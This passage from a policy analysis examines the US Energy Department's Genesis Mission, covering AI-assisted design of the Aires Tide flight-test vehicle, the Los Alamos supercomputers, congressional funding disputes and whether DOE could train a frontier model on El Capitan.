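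The rules of the competition help explain the absence of weapons work. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), the topics cover only a subset of the national challenges. Even a small team needs partners from at least two of three groups: the national laboratories, industry, and universities or nonprofits. Foreign institutions can also join. Such teams could hardly work on Restricted Data.

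The awards are also small. Most teams received Phase I awards, which are worth $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. If all 23 projects are in Phase I, they will receive between $11.5 million and $17.3 million in total, to share with their partners. By comparison, NNSA's Amazon pilot cost $10 million.

Some of the open research could still help weapons designers. One Sandia project will build a model of complex flows that respects physical constraints and estimates its own uncertainty, and the 2023 strategy identified a need for such methods. It is too early to judge the results. Selection did not guarantee funding, and DOE will wait at least six months after Phase I projects start before deciding which can apply for larger awards. By November 2026 the portfolio had grown to 297 projects, according to DOE's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

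### Mission and Vision

Los Alamos is preparing two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Los Alamos National Laboratory says Mission will run only classified work and will replace Crossroads, its current machine for weapons simulation. Vision will take on Venado's original role in open science. NVIDIA expects Vision to let more scientists try out methods and train models before they move to higher-consequence work. Venado and El Capitan can no longer easily serve that purpose because both are now on classified networks.

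Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build Mission and Vision with Nvidia's Vera processors and Rubin graphics chips, which do most of the AI calculations. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) gives design targets for each processor of over three times the performance of Crossroads, and for each graphics chip of over 12 times the AI performance of Venado. HPE promises that Mission as a whole will have four times the performance of the previous system. Starlight, the first stage of Mission, was due to arrive in late 2026, and full deployment of both systems will follow in 2027 and 2028.

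NNSA (2026) presents the two machines as an example of the kind of partnership the Genesis Mission calls for. But Los Alamos and Nvidia have worked together on processors for more than a decade, and Mission is the fifth in a series of large ASC machines. ASC would probably have replaced Crossroads even without the order.

### Aires Tide

The most complete example of weapons-related work under Genesis is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped flight test vehicle about 11 feet (3.4 metres) tall. Vehicles like this carry instruments that measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. The three weapons laboratories developed Aires Tide with NNSA's Kansas City plant. NNSA (2026) called it the "first tangible demonstration" of the Genesis platform.

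The AI worked on the vehicle's internal layout and structure, including the positions of sensors and power connections, and on the vehicle's ability to withstand heat and stress. Daniel Turner, Sandia's lead for the project, explained the process in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. The engineers connected an AI model to their simulation tools and gave it a goal, such as holding the payload in place without letting it overheat. The AI ran simulations, compared the results and offered several designs, so the engineers didn't have to set up each run by hand. El Capitan calculated heat flow and vibration, and Venado also supported the design.

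The AI was a licensed commercial model. Williams writes that it had guardrails configured for national security work and ran on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. SIGNAL Media calls it "OpenAI Version 3", presumably the o3 model that Los Alamos had installed on Venado in 2025. If so, the weapons laboratories' first showpiece for Genesis depended on an arrangement that predated Genesis.

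According to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026), the team printed the body in Inconel, a heat-resistant nickel alloy. They printed its seven pieces together, nested inside one another, in less than six days. The team had already made a carbon-fibre prototype, in January 2026, and several smaller versions.

In May, hydrogen balloons released two of the smaller vehicles from about 32,000 feet over an army test site in Utah. Sensors recorded shock and vibration, and the team recovered one of the two vehicles. Sandia describes the vehicle shown in its test photographs as a half-scale model. The full-size Inconel version went on display at a fair in Washington.

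NNSA says that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia's dates suggest a smaller gain in speed. Sandia says the work took five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, instead of the usual two years, which is about five times faster. The balloon flights came two months later, so if the two-year figure includes flight tests, development took at least seven months and was at most a little over three times faster. NNSA may have used a different baseline, but its announcement does not give one. The work also began at least three weeks before the order that NNSA credits for it.

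The cost saving is harder to assess, because NNSA gave a ratio but no dollar amounts. Turner said the team had data from comparable projects, but the interview does not include them. Outside coverage adds little. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) attributes both figures to the agency, and *US engineers develop Aires Tide flight-test vehicle in five months* (Sampson, 2026) counts the flight tests within the five months, which contradicts Sandia's dates. The vehicle clearly exists and flew in a smaller form, but the claims about time and money depend on statements by NNSA and its laboratories.

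Even if the ratios are right, they don't measure what AI contributed, because the team changed the design method, the manufacturing process and the pace of work at once. Printing seven pieces together would have saved time with a human design too. A fair test would have a second team design the same vehicle without AI and print it on the same machine.

The flights were also much gentler than a warhead's re-entry. An object that falls 32,000 feet reaches at most about 440 metres per second, even without air resistance. A warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000 metres per second, with roughly 250 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. The drops could show that a printed vehicle stays stable and returns data, but they could not test whether it could withstand the heat of re-entry.

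Sandia says Aires Tide is a concept demonstrator and not for production. A certified weapon has to survive decades in storage, stay safe in an accident and produce the intended nuclear yield. A plant must also be able to make many copies to the same standard. The project tested none of this. The project suited AI because engineers could simulate the structure well and then check the results in flight. If one vehicle failed, they could print another within weeks. The testing moratorium rules out an equivalent test of a warhead's nuclear performance, so faster design would produce more candidates without a new way to find out which ones work.

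Still, the project showed that the laboratories can connect a commercial model to their simulation codes, use it on classified machines and turn the results into hardware. Turner said that getting laboratories and plants in different places to share design files was harder than the technology. ASC had described the same problem of scattered data in 2023.

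## Funding decisions and the dispute over government-built frontier AI

In July 2025, several months before the Genesis Mission existed, Congress put new money into AI at DOE through a reconciliation act, a kind of budget law that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Section 50404, "Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models", provided $150 million for AI partnerships between the national laboratories and companies, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy re-organization* (2025). The act separately gave NNSA $3.885 billion for weapons work, including $115 million for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). NNSA has until the end of fiscal year 2029 to use the money.

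### From the 2025 act to the December 2026 stopgap

Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, announced its first $320 million in awards at a House hearing on 10 December 2025. Part of the money was for the American Science Cloud, a shared computing service, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that national laboratories received most of the money. DOE then invited bids for another $294 million to fund teams working on the national challenges.

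These two rounds total $614 million. Even all of the reconciliation act's AI money, including NNSA's share, would have covered only 43 per cent of that. IFP, a Washington think tank, traces most of the funding to DOE's regular appropriations and to money laboratories set aside for their own research ideas. Genesis has therefore run mainly on budgets DOE already had.

The regular appropriation for fiscal year 2026 became law in January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. It gave ASC $865.99 million, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill* describes as $15.99 million more than the 2025 spending plan. Inflation probably offset this increase of less than 2 per cent. The reconciliation act's $115 million for NNSA is about seven times as large as ASC's increase, but it is a single sum for several years.

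In April 2026 the administration requested much more money for fiscal year 2027, including $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis. The House Appropriations Committee approved its own bill in May. The percentages in the table are relative to the amounts enacted for fiscal year 2026, as reported by the Congressional Research Service and the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

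| | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of AI and Quantum | None | $1.2 billion | None |
| Office of Science | $8.250 billion | $7.139 billion (−13%) | $8.525 billion (+3%) |
| Science's computing research programme | $1.116 billion | $1.104 billion (−1%) | $1.175 billion (+5%) |
| NNSA | $25.404 billion | $32.801 billion (+29%) | $27.072 billion (+7%) |
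| NNSA's Weapons Activities account | $20.378 billion | $27.441 billion (+35%) | $22.069 billion (+8%) |

The House Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) presents the same $8.525 billion for the Office of Science as an increase of $125 million, not $275 million, because it starts from a 2026 "program level" of $8.4 billion. This higher baseline may include the $150 million in section 50404, since the two increases differ by that amount.

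ASC's budget is only about 4 per cent of the Weapons Activities account, so a large rise in the account could bring little extra money for the supercomputers. Plutonium work alone makes up $2.28 billion of the requested $7.06 billion increase.

Sources also disagree about where the new office's $1.2 billion would have come from. The House Science Committee's staff wrote that the request moved the money out of the Office of Science. The Congressional Research Service traces it to unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure act. The latter account is probably right because it follows DOE's budget documents, but the staff's description is understandable, since the same request would have cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion.

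House appropriators refused the infrastructure money, and their report does not mention the new office. This was not necessarily a judgment on Genesis. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*, the committee funded only two of the six new offices or accounts the administration had proposed at DOE, and both mostly regroup existing programmes.

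The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November. It also rejected the $1.2 billion requested for the new office, and recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three existing DOE offices, as Wilkinson reported. That is 39 per cent of the request, although the request also covered quantum research. In early December Congress had not agreed on a final bill, and DOE and its laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires at midnight on 11 December.

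### What the "$5 billion" contains

In July 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) and *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported commitments by federal agencies, about 15 of which are taking part. The headlines made the mission look much better funded, but the $5 billion is neither a DOE budget nor an appropriation for Genesis, and the agencies would presumably have spent much of it on research anyway.

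Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing time, model access, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. A laboratory can't use these to pay a physicist or clean up a data set. The $2.5 billion figure also depends on how the companies price their own services.

DOE's awards are much smaller. In October the department announced $159 million for larger, Phase II projects and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The $159 million may well be part of the earlier $294 million competition, so adding up the announcements would probably count some money twice.

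### Support in Congress, with conditions

At the December 2025 hearing, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, Brian Babin, supported the mission. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was more worried about DOE's simultaneous reorganisation. He did not want offices that still exist in name but have shrunk to "five desks and a telephone", according to Nimitz Tech's summary (2025). Genesis needs DOE staff who can write contracts, vet users and judge whether a project has worked, as well as people who can train models.

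The 2027 request would cut funding for biological and environmental research by 54 per cent from its 2026 level and for basic energy sciences by 20 per cent, according to a programme-by-programme breakdown by the committee's staff for a June 2026 hearing with Energy Secretary Chris Wright.

House appropriators also backed Genesis but wanted more control over it. They asked for more detail on programme costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). Kuo (2026) reported in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop* that they also told DOE to keep Genesis work consistent with the original purpose of the programmes that fund it. Their report bars DOE from starting new programmes by moving money between existing ones. These conditions are sensible because Genesis has no budget line of its own.

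The committee passed the bill by 34 votes to 25. Democratic objections were mostly about other parts of it. Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrat on the energy subcommittee, criticised the bill for raising funding for defence programmes by 2 per cent and cutting the rest by 6 per cent, compared with 2026. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies* also criticises a 12 per cent cut to nuclear nonproliferation. That cut could affect the weapons laboratories, since they work on detecting secret weapons programmes as well as on warheads.

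Genesis still rests on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. In June, Gil said it would need more research funding and a bipartisan law to last, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). He was discussing a law with members of both chambers. The weapons laboratories need such a law less than the science laboratories do, because Congress authorises NNSA's weapons work every year in the defence authorisation act. If Genesis ended, ASC would still have its legal basis and its budget.

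### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

The most damaging charge against Genesis is that DOE pays for it by cutting research that Congress meant to fund. Almeida (2026), writing on the website of the grant-software company Granted AI, reported that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their fiscal 2026 budgets would be cut by roughly a third, and attributed the cuts to DOE moving money into Genesis. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds.

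Congress did not order such a cut, and it raised funding for DOE's nuclear physics programme by 5 per cent, from $825.6 million in 2025 to $866.1 million in 2026. A third of the programme's budget would be $289 million, nearly as much as the entire first round of Genesis awards. If Almeida's figure is right, it must apply to some research groups or grants and not to the whole programme, which also has to run large accelerators. The figure also comes from a company blog, which is weak evidence for such a serious claim.

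DOE's best defence is that a Genesis project can serve the purpose of the programme that funds it. An AI system that helps to run an accelerator is arguably still nuclear physics. But a researcher who loses a student's salary to pay for that system has still lost money to Genesis, even if DOE has complied with the appropriation. DOE could settle much of the dispute by publishing how much each programme contributed to Genesis and which of its projects shrank as a result. It could start with the cost details that House appropriators requested.

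A related criticism is about the administration's wider science cuts. Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be one part of federal research, not a substitute for other agencies' work (*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

The 2027 request, for example, would have ended funding for DOE's Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, which collects field observations, while paying for AI-assisted earth system models that are meant to use such observations. AI can extract more from existing data, but it can't replace measurements that nobody took. In the administration's defence, Gil wants Congress to spend more on research, and House appropriators would restore most of the funding for this area. By contrast, the same request would have raised the budget of NNSA,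 which oversees the weapons laboratories, by 29 per cent.

### How long El Capitan would need

Critics of FASST doubted that DOE could match the AI companies' computers or hire the 2,000 extra staff that FASST's advocates wanted. Gil accepts part of this criticism and has often spoken about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity.

El Capitan has 44,544 AMD MI300A processors. Each can perform at most about 981 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is common in AI training and much faster than the 64-bit arithmetic used in weapons simulation. The whole machine's peak is therefore 4.37 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. Processors in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that they achieve 40 per cent of the peak. At that rate, El Capitan would complete about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations per day.

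Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use to train their best models, so the size of a 2026 frontier training run is also an assumption. Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such runs had been growing four or five times larger each year, which suggests at least 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> for 2026. For the scientific model in the table, a standard rule of thumb for estimating training computation is six operations per parameter for each token of training data.

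| Training run | Operations | Time on all of El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific model with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About 1 hour |
| California's legal threshold for a frontier model | 10<sup>26</sup> | 66 days |
| Largest runs of 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 331 days |
| Assumed frontier run of 2026 | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,325 days (3.6 years) |

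Training at 8-bit precision could roughly halve these times, but the 2026 run would still take almost two years. The model would be out of date before it was finished, and nobody could use El Capitan for weapons certification during the run. To complete the 2026 run in 90 days at 16-bit precision, DOE would need about 15 machines of El Capitan's size. Developers also need computing for failed experiments and for further training after the main run. The critics are right that DOE cannot build a frontier model with the computers it has, and the $1.2 billion request was too small to change that.

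The first row is more relevant to most of the laboratories' work. Even with only 1 per cent of El Capitan, training the scientific model would take about four days. Preparing reliable data and checking the model's predictions would probably each take much longer. A scientific model trained on large three-dimensional simulations could need far more computing than this example, but it would have to need thousands of times more to match a frontier model.

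A 2025 National Academies study for DOE supports the more modest approach. It recommended that DOE develop foundation models in areas where it has particular strengths, keep investing in conventional simulation, and improve methods for checking models and estimating their uncertainty. DOE could do all of this without training a rival to the leading commercial chatbots.

There is still a case for large models in science. General-purpose models can write code, read technical documents and run other software, and much of that ability has come from scale. The Aires Tide engineers used such a model to operate their simulation tools. A small model of material properties could not have done this, but the laboratories licensed the larger model and did not have to train it.

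A government might want its own frontier model for reasons such as avoiding dependence on a company in an emergency or training on classified data from the start. Giving DOE staff the experience they need to test companies' models is a weaker reason, because they could gain much of it from mid-sized models.

### Suppliers, secrecy and the Manhattan Project

Licensing models solves the laboratories' computing problem but makes them depend on their suppliers. Hill Heat lists Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, AMD and IBM among the corporate collaborators. The wider Genesis consortium has about 70 members. A company that provides cheap access now could raise its prices once laboratories have built their work around its model. It could also stop supporting an old version that engineers have spent months checking.

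DOE has some protection against dependence on a single supplier. It deals with several competing companies, and a model installed on a classified government machine keeps working if the supplier loses interest. The laboratories also own their simulation codes and data, which would be much harder to replace than a language model. To benefit from the competition, though, the laboratories would need to swap one model for another without redoing every check, which is easiest for document search and hardest for weapons design.

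Secrecy makes errors harder to find, because independent researchers cannot test a model trained on Restricted Data and publish its mistakes. The laboratories rely mainly on internal review to catch such errors, and Los Alamos and Livermore already check each other's assessments of nuclear weapons. This works best when the two teams use different methods. If both rely on the same commercial model, or on surrogates trained on the same simulations, they could make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. Keeping at least one line of analysis free of the shared model would reduce this risk, but would sacrifice some of the speed that NNSA wants.

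The administration compares Genesis with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The comparison is useful mainly for conveying urgency. "We just have to act like our life depends on it," Gil told the December 2025 hearing. The comparison also fits the attempt to bring government, universities and industry together, and Los Alamos began as part of the wartime project.

In most other ways, Genesis is very different from the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion at the time (more than $30 billion in today's money) and developed technology that the government controlled. Genesis has no appropriation of its own, and private companies own the most capable models it uses. The Manhattan Project also had one main goal, and a test explosion in July 1945 showed that its design worked. Genesis has 33 challenges and aims to double the productivity and impact of American research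 within a decade. Economists disagree about how to measure research productivity, so DOE may find it hard to show whether Genesis has succeeded.
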